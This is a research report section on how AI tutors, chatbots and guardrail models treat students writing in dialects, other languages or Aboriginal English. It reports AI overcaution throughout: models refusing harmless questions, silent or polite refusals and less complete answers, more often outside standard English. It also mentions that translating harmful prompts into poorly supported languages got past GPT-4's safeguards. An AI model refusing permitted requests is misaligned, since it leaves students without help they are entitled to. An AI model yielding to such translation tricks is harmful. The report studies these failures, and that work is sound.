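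This is a better test of written dialect than a single line of instructions, but the prompts asked the model to judge a stranger's character from one tweet. It is reasonable to decline that, so these were not necessarily over-refusals. After the team fine-tuned the model to treat the two versions alike, refusals fell to 5.5 percent for AAE and 2.9 percent for standard English. The gap stayed at about 3 percentage points, while the ratio between the two rates almost doubled. The model also tended to refuse again when the team repeated a prompt it had refused. If a chatbot tutor behaved the same way, a student who sent a refused question again unchanged would probably get another refusal.

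A model can fail a student without refusing, and the evidence on dialect is stronger for such failures. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They took example questions published by Amazon and used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based grammar converter, to rewrite them in AAE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made each version progressively less formal by removing capitals, then removing punctuation, then adding typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, 120 for each variety including standard English.

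They wrote new prompts because the existing pairs of tweets have flaws. Hofmann and colleagues used AAE tweets and standard English translations by online workers who had been told to fix punctuation and remove emoticons. In more than 10 percent of pairs, the AAE tweet also had more swear words than its translation. Questions about jackets and coffee makers avoid most of these problems.

The team marked a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said that it lacked the information, and as incorrect if it was factually wrong or missed the question. Unsure replies include some that would count as soft refusals if a tutor gave them. Unsure replies were significantly more common for Indian and Singaporean English than for standard English. Incorrect replies were more common for those two varieties and for AAE.

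Many of Rufus's errors came from one feature of grammar, the dropped copula. Rufus got 6 of 108 product questions wrong when they included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" It got 25 of 36 wrong when the same questions omitted "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?", usually by searching for other products. This fits the idea that unfamiliar grammar mainly causes misunderstanding, not false alarms about hostility. The *Macbeth* question with "when he already king" also drops "is".

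Rufus was a new product with a specialised model when the team tested it, and a current tutor may well handle dialect better. The team also built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from the real one. The imitation also gave unsure answers more often when the prompts were in dialect, so the problem wasn't unique to Amazon. It matched Rufus on whether to give an unsure answer more than 90 percent of the time.

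Harvey and colleagues describe how to test Khanmigo in the same way, but they did not run the test. A tutor's replies are harder to score than a shopping assistant's because developers often instruct tutors not to give the answer away. If a student asked "What's 7 times 8?", scorers would have to distinguish a hint, which is good tutoring, from a soft refusal such as "Can you say that another way?", and they would have to do this for every dialect.

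### Typing errors

Many students make typing errors, whatever variety they write in. Rufus gave its worst answers when a prompt contained both dialect and typing errors. When both versions of a prompt had typing errors, it was incorrect significantly more often for Singaporean English than for standard English. A likely reason is that readers can usually work out a mistyped word from the grammar around it, and this is harder for a model when the grammar is unfamiliar.

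For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open models. All the prompts were for writing tasks, such as drafting an argument or editing a text. The models tended to match the prompt's vocabulary and organisation, so a plainly worded, loosely organised request got a plainer, looser reply, but they did not substantially copy misspellings or grammatical mistakes.

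Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5. For each aspect of fluency, rated on a four-point scale, one additional point for the prompt raised the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add 0.1 to 0.4 points. The effect of any one aspect is modest, but a learner who is weak in several would lose more. The scoring model agreed only moderately with two human raters (a correlation of 0.55). The study did not measure refusals, and none of these experiments shows whether typing errors make a chatbot model refuse more often.

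### What the model knows about a student

Of the three signals, stated identity has the clearest effect on refusals. It raised them in some models, sometimes by a lot, and had no effect in others. AAE made little measurable difference to refusals, and refusals fell for one line of Singlish. However, dialect made one widely used chatbot misunderstand questions far more often, and typing errors made this worse. An AAE speaker using a tutor is therefore more likely to get a confused reply than an explicit refusal from the model, although a separate filter could block the message first.

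The results on stated identity could still matter for students who never mention who they are. Some chatbots remember what users have told them in earlier conversations, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that such memories could work like the biographies in their experiment. Schools hold more information than most chatbots could collect, including students' ages and whether they are still learning English. If a developer gives the model those records to help it adapt its explanations, the model receives a biography with every question, and the student and teacher may not know.

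## Multilingual learners and messages that mix languages

A Spanish-speaking student could ask the question about *Macbeth* in at least three ways. In Spanish, it would be "¿Por qué Macbeth sigue matando gente si ya es rey?" A student who mixes languages might type "¿Por qué Macbeth keeps killing people si ya es rey?", and one who is still learning English might type "Why Macbeth continue to kill the people if he is already king?" A filter could treat these invented examples differently. For example, an English word list that contained "killing" would match only the second.

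Almost all the evidence concerns messages written entirely in another language. Several teams have translated prompts into other languages and counted how often models refuse them or filters flag them. The evidence on mixed-language messages is limited to a few examples and some measurements of related kinds of text, and claims about learner English are mostly inference. The translated prompts are probably tidier than what students type, since translators or software produced most of them from finished English sentences.

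### Harmless questions in the home language

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. Researchers wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers translated them. In each language, 125 of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala.

Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, refused 61.6 percent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi (77 of 125), 30.4 percent in Bengali, and 24.0 percent in Odia. Qwen1.5-7B, also a small model, refused between 21.6 and 33.6 percent in six languages. The paper reports that Llama models had similar rates in most languages, but only one of the ten highest rates it lists is for a Llama model, 23.2 percent for Llama 4 in Telugu. The 110 combinations of model and language outside the top ten therefore had rates no higher than 21.6 percent. Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini refused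 the fewest harmless prompts.

GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators checked 5 percent of the replies, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Punjabi, the language with the highest refusal rate, agreement was 0.60, the second lowest of the 12 languages. Only clear refusals counted as refusals. Vague or nonsensical replies counted as ambiguous, and factually wrong ones as unsafe. The team cut replies off at 200 tokens, and GPT-4o labelled one Kannada reply ambiguous because it was incomplete.

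These labels suggest that Qwen's main problem was unsafe or ambiguous replies rather than refusals. GPT-4o labeled only 4.55 percent of Qwen's 6,000 replies safe, or about 273. Even if all of those answered harmless prompts, they would cover just 18 percent of the 1,500 in the test. Qwen refused at most about a third of the harmless prompts, so at least 48 percent of its replies to them must have been unsafe or ambiguous. A student who relied on this model in Gujarati would have got a wrong or muddled answer more often than a refusal.

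Some models in the study often refused harmless questions in South Asian languages. The study reports no refusal rate for the same questions in English, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the language.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten African languages, tried three commercial models as graders of other models' replies. Even after up to three retries, Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to return 3.4 percent of judgements on harmless English prompts (12 of 350) and 10.8 percent on harmless prompts in African languages (40 of 370). That gap is too large to be chance. The models from Google and OpenAI blocked none of 823 harmless prompts. The models were grading replies for safety rather than answering students, and a filter around Claude could have done the blocking, but the result is still evidence that a recent commercial system can turn away harmless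 material more often when it isn't in English.

Larger open models do better than Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, by Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), four of them refused 6.9 percent of harmless requests in five Indian languages, even counting replies that gave no real help without saying so. When the request followed a note that the conversation was a formal safety test, the rate rose to 11.3 percent. In English, the same note raised refusals by only 1.1 percentage points. School chatbots often have hidden instructions that stress safety, and these might also have a stronger effect in other languages than in English, but the study didn't test them. A note saying only that replies were logged to improve the service changed refusals of harmless requests by less than half a percentage point.

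### What safety training adds

A model may perform worse in one language because it is less capable in that language or because its safety training made it more cautious there. To separate these causes, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four models with copies that had lost most of their ability to refuse. The copies came from abliteration, a technique that finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, then removes that pattern from the weights without retraining. If a model is weak in Thai, its copy should be too, so the difference between them should mostly reflect safety training.

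The team used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). GPT-4o translated them. The table shows the percentage of questions that the ordinary models refused in the hardest of three collections, with 100 questions per language.

| Language | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 22 | 12 | 10 | 17 |
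| French | 46 | 23 | 33 | 15 |
| Chinese | 37 | 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Vietnamese | 53 | 26 | 19 | 16 |
| Arabic | 46 | 25 | 14 | 14 |
| Korean | 33 | 25 | 11 | 9 |
| Thai | 41 | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| Ukrainian | 52 | 39 | 19 | 9 |

The abliterated copies refused no more than 5 percent of the questions in any language, so nearly all these refusals depend on what abliteration removed. Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused more often in every other language than in English. Llama refused far more often in French than in English, but about as often in Chinese and Korean. Qwen3 refused less often than in English in six of the seven languages. Differences of a few percentage points mean little with 100 questions.

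Some of the questions are more sensitive than the one about Python. One is about historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them, and a school might reasonably want a chatbot to decline part of it. But the English version has the same content, so the content can't explain a gap in refusals between languages.

Yoon and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini judge which version's reply was more helpful. They call the copy's win rate the "safety cost". Averaged over five languages (Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai), the safety cost was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. The difference was only 0.6 points for Llama, and for Qwen3 the safety cost was 10.3 points lower than in English. Yoon and colleagues conclude that users of other languages consistently face a higher safety cost, but their results clearly support this for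 only two of the four models.

The word "cost" can also be misleading, because Gemma's safety training did not make its replies worse overall than the copy's in any of these languages. Gemma's copy won about 17.5 percent of the time in English and 37 percent in the other languages, and a rate below 50 percent means the ordinary model's replies were better on balance. The ordinary model's advantage was much smaller outside English.

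When the team compared only replies of similar length, the gap remained but shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary requests that should not set off any safety mechanism, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap is therefore specific to questions that sound sensitive, which in a school would include many about war, drugs or health.

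Outright refusals account for most of the disadvantage in the hardest collection but much less of it in the other two. When both versions answered, the preferred reply usually had more practical detail or covered more of the topic. A student who asks in Korean may therefore get a less detailed or less complete answer than the model could have given, which is a silent refusal by this report's definition.

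The team then trained two copies of a small Qwen model on data that differed in only 20,000 examples. One copy's examples were general instructions in several languages, while the other's were safety examples in English. The safety cost was 57.9 percent in English and averaged 41.6 percent in four other languages. Safety training in English alone thus made this model most cautious in English, which fits the reversed pattern in Qwen3.

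### Do models refuse what they do not understand?

Models may refuse prompts in other languages because they do not understand them. Mistral's results in Punjabi fit this explanation, as does a broader pattern in IndicSafe, where refusal rates across all prompts were high in languages with little training text, such as Odia and Punjabi.

Other results don't fit the idea that models refuse more in languages with less training text. Llama refused 33 percent of the hard questions in French, which has plenty of training text, and 7 percent in Thai, which has much less. All four of Yoon's models refused more in Vietnamese than in Thai, although the team classes Vietnamese as better resourced. Qwen1.5 refused harmless prompts most often in Hindi, the best supported of the languages in which its refusal rate was high.

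Models also often comply *more* with harmful requests in poorly supported languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which translating harmful prompts into such languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Recent gaps are smaller. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes tested two open models in ten languages and found safeguards slightly weaker outside English. The share of acceptable replies generally stayed within 10 to 15 percent of the English figure.

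A model can refuse too many harmless questions and answer too many harmful ones in the same language. In Vietnamese, Gemma refused 53 percent of the hard harmless questions, compared with 22 percent in English, and gave unsafe replies to 8.3 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 5.4 percent in English. The most likely explanation is that models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in some languages. Whether this leads to more refusals, more compliance or both depends on how cautious the model is.

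Some apparent refusals are unintended. Azime and colleagues call it "incidental non-assistance" when a reply fails to help because it is incomplete, irrelevant or unreadable. On a language quality scale of 0 to 100, GPT-OSS 20B's replies scored 53.7 in English and 6.4 in the African languages. Replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer commercial model, scored 99.0 and 86.2. A failed reply may affect a student the same way a refusal does, but loosening the safety rules would not fix it.

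Counts of explicit refusals can also miss polite, indirect ones. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided direct rejection in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, languages in which annotators thought it would seem impolite. Students writing in these languages may find it harder to tell that the chatbot has refused.

### Guardrail models outside English

Guardrail models face a similar problem. AFRIGUARD tests them with harmless and harmful requests built from the same situation. One harmless request in Swahili is for the legal requirements for registering a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its harmful counterpart is for a fraudulent email made to look like it comes from the UN refugee agency there. The test set has about 1,000 such requests per language.

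Nearly half the guardrail models had F1 scores of 53.1 percent or lower in the African languages, barely better than random guessing on a set split evenly between harmful and harmless requests. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guardrail models, including ShieldGemma and PolyGuard, tended to flag harmless ones. A school that switched guardrail models could therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. General-purpose commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds.

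Sabadin and colleagues ran a harder test with five open systems in 11 languages. The harmless sentences were designed to resemble hate speech, for example by quoting it to object to it. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that a word list and two guardrail models flagged, and the percentage of hateful ones they missed, in five of the languages.

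| Language | Word list: flagged | Word list: missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: missed | PolyGuard: flagged | PolyGuard: missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 52.7 | 60.7 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 | 62.9 | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 | 54.3 | 23.0 | 24.3 | 61.2 | 5.7 |
| Arabic | 4.3 | 100.0 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 | 100.0 | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

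PolyGuard flagged most of the harmless sentences in every language, including English. Both guardrail models' wrong flags varied between languages no more than chance would produce, but their misses varied a great deal. The paper nevertheless presents Arabic as a language in which PolyGuard fails in both ways. PolyGuard did miss far more hate in Arabic than in English, but the paper's own test gives no good reason to think it over-flagged Arabic more than other languages.

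These percentages are a poor guide to how the guardrail models would handle homework. The sentences are statements about social groups, written to be difficult, and both models were designed to check requests to a chatbot. The team also has a commercial interest in the subject, since all three members have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour.

A more capable filter may not help every group of students. The team measured how well each model ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average score from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic. The score for Hindi in Latin letters stayed at 0.54.

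### Mandarin as people write it in Taiwan

A filter that supports a language may still handle one region's version of it badly. In Taiwan, for example, the Mandarin word *xífù* commonly means "daughter-in-law", but elsewhere it often means "wife". *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested guardrail models on 665 prompts from Taiwan, 133 of them harmful. The prompts came from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and posts on a popular discussion board, and a language model generated some of the harmful ones.

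Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 14 of the 532 harmless prompts (2.6 percent) and missed 58 of the harmful ones (43.6 percent). About 69 percent of the missed prompts used a style of mock question common on Taiwanese forums, which can make an insult look like a request for information.

Qwen3Guard, at its strict setting, missed less harm but wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts (3.9 percent), 18 of them about politics. One asked the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement about the war in Ukraine and what it meant for Taiwan. A civics teacher could assign that as homework, and a Taiwanese student might see nothing sensitive in it. Here the subjects the filter restricts matter more than any unfamiliar grammar.

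Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard further on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts to make TWGuard, which wrongly flagged about one harmless prompt and missed about eight harmful ones. TWGuard had an advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same collection and were labelled by the same team. The harmless prompts were also chosen from those that existing moderation tools had scored as low in toxicity, so all the models may raise more false alarms in real use. The team didn't run a matching test on Mandarin from elsewhere, and Mandarin isn't on Llama Guard's list of supported languages, so some of Llama Guard's misses may reflect weak Mandarin in general.

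### Two languages in one message

Sabadin and colleagues describe error rates on mixed-language text as "largely unknown" because test sets rarely include it. They cite an experiment by Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) in which queries that mixed languages drew unsafe replies more often than English queries. This is evidence that models miss harm in mixed-language text, but we can infer little from it about how they treat harmless mixed-language questions.

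The measurements closest to mixed-language messages involve Hindi typed in Latin letters, which is common, especially in informal messages that also contain English. The word list in the table above stored its Hindi entries in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, so it matched nothing. Its false positive rate was zero, but it missed every hateful sentence. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, and missed the most hate. A school that looked only at false positives would conclude that these filters treated Hindi speakers best.

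In one example of true mixing from Taiwan, Llama Guard missed a prompt that was mostly Mandarin but contained a crude sexual term from Taiwanese Hokkien, spelled with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. Slang that Singlish borrows from other languages causes the same difficulty for Singaporean filters.

All these examples involve missed harm, but filters could plausibly also flag harmless messages that mix languages. If a filter recognises only the English words in the mixed question about *Macbeth*, it will pick up "keeps killing people" but miss the mention of a king that makes the meaning clear. MagicSchool's "spam or nonsense" category might also catch the mixture. These mechanisms are guesses, and testing them would require matched pairs of harmless questions, with one version in a single language and the other in two.

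### English with learners' errors

No study in this section sent a filter or chatbot the same question with and without a learner's errors and counted the refusals. The experiments described earlier come closest, but the questions that accompanied the biographies of users with limited English were in standard English, Zhou and colleagues did not measure refusals, and the test of misspelled image prompts used random typos.

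Typos are an imperfect substitute for learners' errors, which often follow patterns from the home language. A learner may leave out a verb or an article because the home language does not need one. Amazon's shopping assistant had trouble with dialect questions that left out "is", so it might also have misunderstood learners' questions that left it out.

Learners can confuse words that look alike in two languages. The Spanish verb *molestar* means "to bother", so a learner who wanted to say that a brother interrupts homework could write "My brother molests me when I study." A filter would have good reason to treat that as a report of abuse, and so would a teacher who didn't know Spanish. Making the filter ignore the sentence would be dangerous because another student might mean it literally, so someone who knows the student's language would have to ask what the student meant.

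## Indigenous English speakers

A filter may misread a student who speaks Aboriginal English even when the student has used a word correctly, because the word can mean something else in standard English. This differs from a learner's mistake, such as writing "molests" to mean "bothers". Nobody appears to have measured how often filters misread Aboriginal English, although several Australian states already give school students chatbots. The evidence comes from linguists' descriptions of the variety, interviews about voice technology, and a paper on building speech recognition for its speakers.

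### Light and heavy varieties

An estimated 80 percent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English, according to the University of Western Australia's *10 ways Aboriginal Australians made English their own* (2021). It is the first and only language of many Aboriginal children. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) traces the dialect's origins to forced contact between Indigenous people and British colonists. Governments later took Aboriginal children from their families, made pupils speak English and forbade them to speak their own languages.

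Linguists place varieties of Aboriginal English on a scale from light to heavy. Most speakers use light varieties, which resemble standard Australian English. The heaviest are close to Kriol, a separate language of northern Australia that takes much of its vocabulary from English. In a heavy variety, "He never bin la court" means that he or she didn't go to court. Linguists disagree about whether these varieties are one dialect or several. *Aboriginal English in the Courts*, a Queensland Government handbook for judges and lawyers, reports differences even between communities 100 kilometres apart.

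Light varieties may be riskier for software than heavy ones. According to the handbook, speakers of Aboriginal English and standard English can misunderstand each other without realizing it. A chatbot that can't parse a heavy variety will probably ask the student to rephrase, but one that reads a light variety as standard English could confidently misinterpret it.

Adults at school misjudge these varieties too. *About 'new' contact languages*, from PETAA, an Australian association of English teachers, warns that people can mistake them for careless English. *Home language variation in the narratives* (2024) found that all the First Nations children studied used some features of their home language, but in very different amounts. Their grammar was more accurate by the rules of their home language than by the school's, so a teacher or speech pathologist who knows only the school's rules could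 mistake a dialect for a language disorder.

### Grammar and familiar words

Some of the grammar of Aboriginal English resembles that of AAE. Speakers often leave out forms of "be", as in "she wicked big", and use double negatives, as in "No one got out of no motor". Leaving out "is" often confused Amazon's shopping assistant, though that test didn't include Aboriginal English.

Other differences are easier to miss. "I never put them on" can refer to a single occasion, meaning "I didn't put them on." "That was the biggest fight" can mean "That was a very big fight," so a student's account could make a lunchtime argument sound worse than it was.

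The vocabulary is a more obvious risk for a filter. In *Indigenous Interpreting Issues for Courts* (2002), the linguist Michael Cooke calls "kill" a notorious trap for inexperienced police officers and lawyers, because in many varieties it means to hit or injure. The table adds words from the Queensland handbook and the University of Western Australia article. Its last column is guesswork, because no one has tested a filter on sentences speakers have written using these words.

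| Word or phrase | Meaning in Aboriginal English | Possible misreading by a filter |
|---|---|---|
| deadly | really good | violence or danger |
| kill | hit, strike or injure | a death or a threat to kill |
| choke down | pass out or go to sleep | strangling or self-harm |
| cruel, as in "cruel tired" | very | abuse |
| growl | scold | aggression |
| shame | embarrassed | serious distress |

A filter may not misjudge all of these expressions. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test in which four hate speech classifiers correctly judged almost all harmless swearing, but only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless reclaimed slurs. They suggest that the training data included plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. By that reasoning, filters may rarely misjudge "deadly", because people in Ireland also use it as praise and that use is probably common in training text.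 "Choke down", meaning to fall asleep, must be much rarer there.

"Kill" is harder to deal with, because a student who writes "I'll kill him" and means "I'll hit him" has still made a threat, and a teacher may need to know about it. The filter would overestimate how serious the threat is, which could still mean a longer ban on a platform like Mathspace's.

A developer also can't simply tell the software to substitute the Aboriginal English meaning of a word. Cooke analysed a police interview in which a man admitted to having sex with a woman who he said was "asleep". His lawyer argued that he had meant "lying down", which "sleep" can mean in Aboriginal English. The man mixed Aboriginal English with standard English in the interview, but he also explained the word himself, using alternatives that included "drunk" and "passed out". Cooke concluded that the interview didn't support the lawyer's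 reading. Many speakers move between varieties within a conversation, so working out what a word means may require the whole conversation and someone who knows both varieties.

### Questions, hints and agreement

Aboriginal English speakers often phrase questions as statements, such as "That's your Auntie?" They may also find direct questions intrusive, especially ones about personal or detailed matters. The Queensland handbook describes a more customary approach, in which people offer some information of their own, hint at what they want to know and leave time for a reply.

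A chatbot could mistake a hint for a remark and fail to answer it. Current language models probably handle questions phrased as statements well, since these are common in all casual English, so hints seem more likely to cause problems. Homework may be less affected than personal conversation. Hutchinson and colleagues note that direct questions are more acceptable in teaching, where people are used to instructors asking them.

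The handbook also warns of "gratuitous concurrence", a habit of answering "yes" to show cooperation or resignation, whether or not the person understands the question or agrees with it. In one example, a person answers "yes" both when asked "do you have to tell me that story?" and when asked whether they are telling it because they want to. The habit is most common when a questioner with authority asks a string of yes/no questions.

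This could matter if a safety system follows up a flag by asking, "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" A "yes" might be true or just polite agreement. Dismissing it as politeness would be dangerous, and the handbook says that further yes/no questions are likely to produce the same kind of answer. It advises asking people to explain in their own words. These observations come from courts and police interviews, and it is unclear whether people respond to software in the same way.

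### The Western Australian interviews

*'We gotta act white'* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) describes Indigenous-led interviews with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander speakers of Aboriginal English about voice-operated consumer products. Amy, 25, asked a device to call one of her sisters, and it began calling a former boss. Tina, 49, could not get a device to play "Bindi Bindi", a song by the Aboriginal artist Gina Williams. The title means "butterfly" in the Nyungar language of southwest Western Australia.

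Many interviewees said that the technology worked well only for white people. To get it to work, they switched to what they called a "customer service voice" or a "professional white voice". Most adult speakers already do this at work or with non-Indigenous people, much as many AAE speakers change how they talk. With the technology, they also did it at home, such as when phoning a friend while cooking.

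Some interviewees blamed themselves when a device failed. One wondered, "am I a real slow learner?" Earlier research found that speakers of mainstream English tend to blame the technology. Students might also blame themselves if a tutor keeps asking them to rephrase.

The interviewees still wanted the products to improve. They described "feeling cool" when a device understood them, and wanted it to recognise words such as "dardy", which means "cool". They also cautioned developers that Aboriginal people don't all sound alike.

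Interviews like these are good evidence of how a failure feels and what people do to avoid another, which an error count would miss, but they can't establish how often devices fail. The article doesn't give the number of interviewees or compare them with other Australians using the same devices, and the three people it names are adults, not students.

### When a wrong transcript reaches a filter

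A speech recognition error also differs from a refusal. Amy's device misrecognized her speech and carried out the wrong instruction, rather than declining her request as harmful. Typing the same request in Aboriginal English would have avoided that error, though other parts of the software might still have misinterpreted it.

The two problems combine when a chatbot transcribes speech and passes the text to a filter. The Queensland handbook gives examples of human listeners mishearing speech. A court transcript recorded "open the guts" as "open the cuts". In another example, a listener hears "We had a fight" as "We had a bite". If software made the same mistakes, the first might look like a reference to self-harm, and the second would hide a fight from the filter. A student who never saw the transcript could not tell why the chatbot reacted as it did.

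### Risks in collecting more speech

The obvious remedy is to train speech recognition on more Aboriginal English, which Google and the University of Western Australia are working on together. Hutchinson and colleagues use this project to examine what could go wrong, and believe their paper is the first about technology for this language community.

If the recordings come from too few places, or only from light varieties, the software will still fail many speakers. People who feel uneasy while being recorded may switch to standard English, which defeats the purpose of recording them. The team also doubts that everyone wants the technology, since some speakers may prefer to use standard English with a machine.

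The remaining risks come from collecting the speech. In an earlier study, two members of the team recorded people "yarning", an Indigenous style of conversation and storytelling. With no set questions, people talked about dispossession, trauma and suicide. Those recordings are closed to outsiders, and the researchers decided that a project supplying data to Google should not use free yarning. An Indigenous-owned firm designed picture prompts on general topics instead. Participants can record at home, and Indigenous research assistants check for culturally unsafe material and erase it before anyone shares the recordings.

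The university will own the recordings, and Google will own any models it trains on them. An Indigenous advisory committee meets quarterly and has a say in how widely the recordings are shared. The research agreement's clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property is fairly weak, because it commits the parties to work out how far Australian protocols should apply without binding them to any particular protocol. The team acknowledges that the community did not have full control, because Google set the project's technical goal.

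Success is also difficult to measure. The usual measure, word error rate, divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words in a reference transcript. It counts "Black" as an error if the reference has "Blak", a spelling that some Indigenous people choose deliberately. The team plans to build a list of accepted variants and to ask community members which errors matter to them.

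### Why text filters remain untested

There is no known published test of text moderation on Aboriginal English, Māori English, or the Englishes of First Nations people in Canada or Native Americans. One may exist, particularly for a North American variety, but it isn't easy to find.

The closest substitute is a study of generated dialect. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) used Multi-VALUE's grammar rules to convert statements that people had rated for toxicity into ten English dialects. Three fairly small open models then rated the toxicity of each version from 1 to 5. All three agreed with the human ratings most often in standard English, but their agreement was only 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points lower on average in the dialects.

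Those figures are averages over ten dialects, so they don't show the results for any one dialect. They also don't show whether the models rated dialect as more or less toxic. The prompt also told the models that the statements were in various dialects and asked them to consider how dialect affected their judgement. Sap and colleagues found that similar information made human raters more lenient, so an ordinary filter without that prompt might do worse.

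Grammar rules are also a poor way to test the vocabulary in the table above, since they don't replace "hit" with "kill" or "fall asleep" with "choke down". Only speakers could write realistic test messages with those words.

Real text is scarce because Aboriginal English is mainly a spoken variety. It has no standard spelling, and even the name Nyungar has several accepted forms. Existing text is also harder to find because Aboriginal English lacks the standard code that developers use to label languages in datasets and software. The AAE audits had millions of tweets available, but Hutchinson and colleagues based their first transcription guidelines on over 100 hours of YouTube videos.

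Researchers' priorities have also contributed. The team argues that language technology for Indigenous people has focused on ancestral languages, partly because newer varieties that developed through contact with English are stigmatized. It cites Māori English as one example of a variety whose speakers typically have to switch to a majority variety to use language technology.

Community control also slows outside research, for good reason. Ziems and colleagues recruited dialect speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Hutchinson and colleagues criticise projects that reduce participation to this kind of online piecework, and want communities to help decide what is collected and who may use it. Researchers could still test the filter on messages that speakers write and own, and publish only its error rates.

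The Google recordings would not be enough for such a test even if they became public. Transcripts of harmless everyday conversation could reveal false alarms, but the project deliberately leaves out stories of trauma and loss, so its recordings can't show whether a filter would detect an Aboriginal English speaker's plea for help.

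## Records from school chatbots and student monitoring

Schools and their software suppliers hold messages that real students wrote and records of which ones the software flagged. Few of these records are public, and the public ones don't identify the dialect of any message. The public records can still show how often software flags students and how often adults later judge a flag mistaken.

### Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp

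The most detailed public record comes from Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp used mainly by low-income middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. Levonian and Henkel (2024), in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, describe a short conversation before maths practice in which GPT-3.5 encouraged students to believe that people get better at maths by working at it.

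Two checks screened every message from the student and from GPT-3.5. The first was a list of unambiguous swear words. Levonian and Henkel knew such lists are inflexible but included one because parents and educators can reason about a list more easily than about a statistical model. A list this narrow would let through a question about "killing" but could still block a friendly message that contained a swear word.

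The second check was OpenAI's moderation service, which scored each message from 0 to 1 in 11 categories. To help set a threshold for each category, 17 educators and system designers from Rising Academies, the school network behind Rori, held 57 test conversations in which they tried to make something go wrong. The team based the thresholds on 39 messages that the testers said the filter should have flagged. The paper describes no similar test with harmless messages.

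When a student's message was flagged as low risk, the system left it out of the text sent to GPT-3.5 and asked the student to continue with a more appropriate message. If the message scored high for self-harm, threats or sexual content involving minors, the system ended the conversation, told the student that a real person needed to look at the message and might get in touch, and emailed the team. Rori then sent no more messages until someone had reviewed the case. Students could tell from either response that their message had been flagged, so neither was a silent refusal.

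In a December 2023 classroom test with 109 students, the system flagged nothing. The highest-scoring student message, at just under 0.05, was a typo. The team then opened the conversation to the public, and students sent 54,384 messages between February and May 2024. The table shows how many of these messages reached each of two score levels. Some messages appear in more than one row.

| Category | Scored 0.1 or more | Scored 0.5 or more |
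|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 141 | 36 |
| Sexual | 28 | 5 |
| Hate | 3 | 1 |
| Violence | 2 | 1 |
| Self-harm (intent) | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm (general) | 1 | 1 |
| Threatening harassment | 1 | 0 |

About 169 messages (0.31 percent) scored at least 0.1 in some category. The system flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000 messages, or at most 43. The team read the 27 conversations containing flagged messages and judged that every flagged message deserved some correction. It disagreed with the grading of the only high-risk flag because the message contained violent language but no sign of self-harm. The team thought the system should have asked the student to use better language instead of abruptly ending the conversation.

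The team also read 48 conversations in which a message had scored at least 0.1 without triggering a flag. In 40 of them, at least one student message needed caution or correction, and GPT-3.5 had responded suitably in 37 of those 40. The other eight contained no such message, so a threshold of 0.1 would have interrupted some students unnecessarily.

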